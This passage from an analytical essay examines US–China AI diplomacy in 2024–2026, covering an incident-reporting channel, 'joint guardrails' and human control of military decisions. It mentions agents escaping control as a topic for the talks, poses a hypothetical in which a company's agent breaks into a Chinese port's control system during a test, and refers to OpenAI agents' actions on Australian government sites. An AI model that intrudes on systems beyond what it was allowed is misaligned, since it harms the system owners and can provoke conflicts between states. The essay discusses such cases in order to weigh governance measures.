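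American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi went further on procedure during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The American announcement matched this but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had mentioned possible topics,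 including agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

The two leaders discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due that month. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

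AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The scope of the agreement is unclear because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military actions. An air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first version but probably not the second.

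VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

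The smallest forum in this comparison has therefore produced the least text. The five-state example implies this result if members' preferences matter more than their number. Washington does not want rules that might slow its companies, and Beijing does not want rules that might keep its own in second place. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says he expects no AI arms-control treaty between them for the foreseeable future.

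### What a channel for two can do

An incident channel could still let one government quickly explain an AI accident to another, which neither the G7 nor the UN can do. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese port during a test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. The G7 has no direct line to the Chinese government, and a General Assembly debate would come days too late. An official who called within the hour to say which company was running the test, and that it had switched the agent off, might prevent retaliation. The risk is realistic, given what OpenAI's agents did on Australian government sites.

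The call would help only if the Chinese side answered and believed what it heard. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, says the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". Technical agencies could use a line to exchange details of a faulty model, whereas a line between defence ministries might do better at preventing a war.

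The AI channel complements the codes but cannot replace them, because it does not set rules about what developers should test or when they should stop. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was similar. It gave them a way to explain themselves in a crisis, but they limited their nuclear arsenals through separate treaties that took years to negotiate.

### Everyone else's claim to a say

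Other countries have little reason to object to the channel itself. It places no duty on them, and a war between the two powers would hurt them badly. They would have more reason to object if the "joint guardrails" became real. Suppose the two governments agreed to bar companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. If only the G7 made such a rule, a start-up in Lagos that builds on free models could turn to a Chinese one. If both powers enforced the rule, the start-up would have almost no alternative, so Nigerians would have a far stronger complaint than they have about the Hiroshima code.

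An agreement between the United States and China could still help wider forums. The experts who doubted the UN's prospects thought they would improve if the two countries cooperated on narrow matters, such as how to respond to incidents with downloadable models. Under the core-first model, the two powers would write the first version and others would join.

The two governments disagree about that second step. Yeni Şafak reports that China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the UN to have the central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If Washington holds to this, no other states will join the two-state core.

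Meanwhile, each power is recruiting partners. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's proposed AI organisation, and the American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues report concern that the two groups will deepen the world's division into two camps. A country that joins either group may gain technology or investment, but the talks about guardrails are between the leaders of the camps.

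The United States and China could meet part of the other states' claim by promising to pass on warnings. They would give up very little, since neither would have to give anyone else a vote on its own rules. If an incident report on the American–Chinese line showed that an agent had also entered systems in Kenya, one of them would tell Kenya's government straight away, as states must do after a nuclear accident. The channel announced in September is bilateral, and its published terms do not provide for warning other countries.
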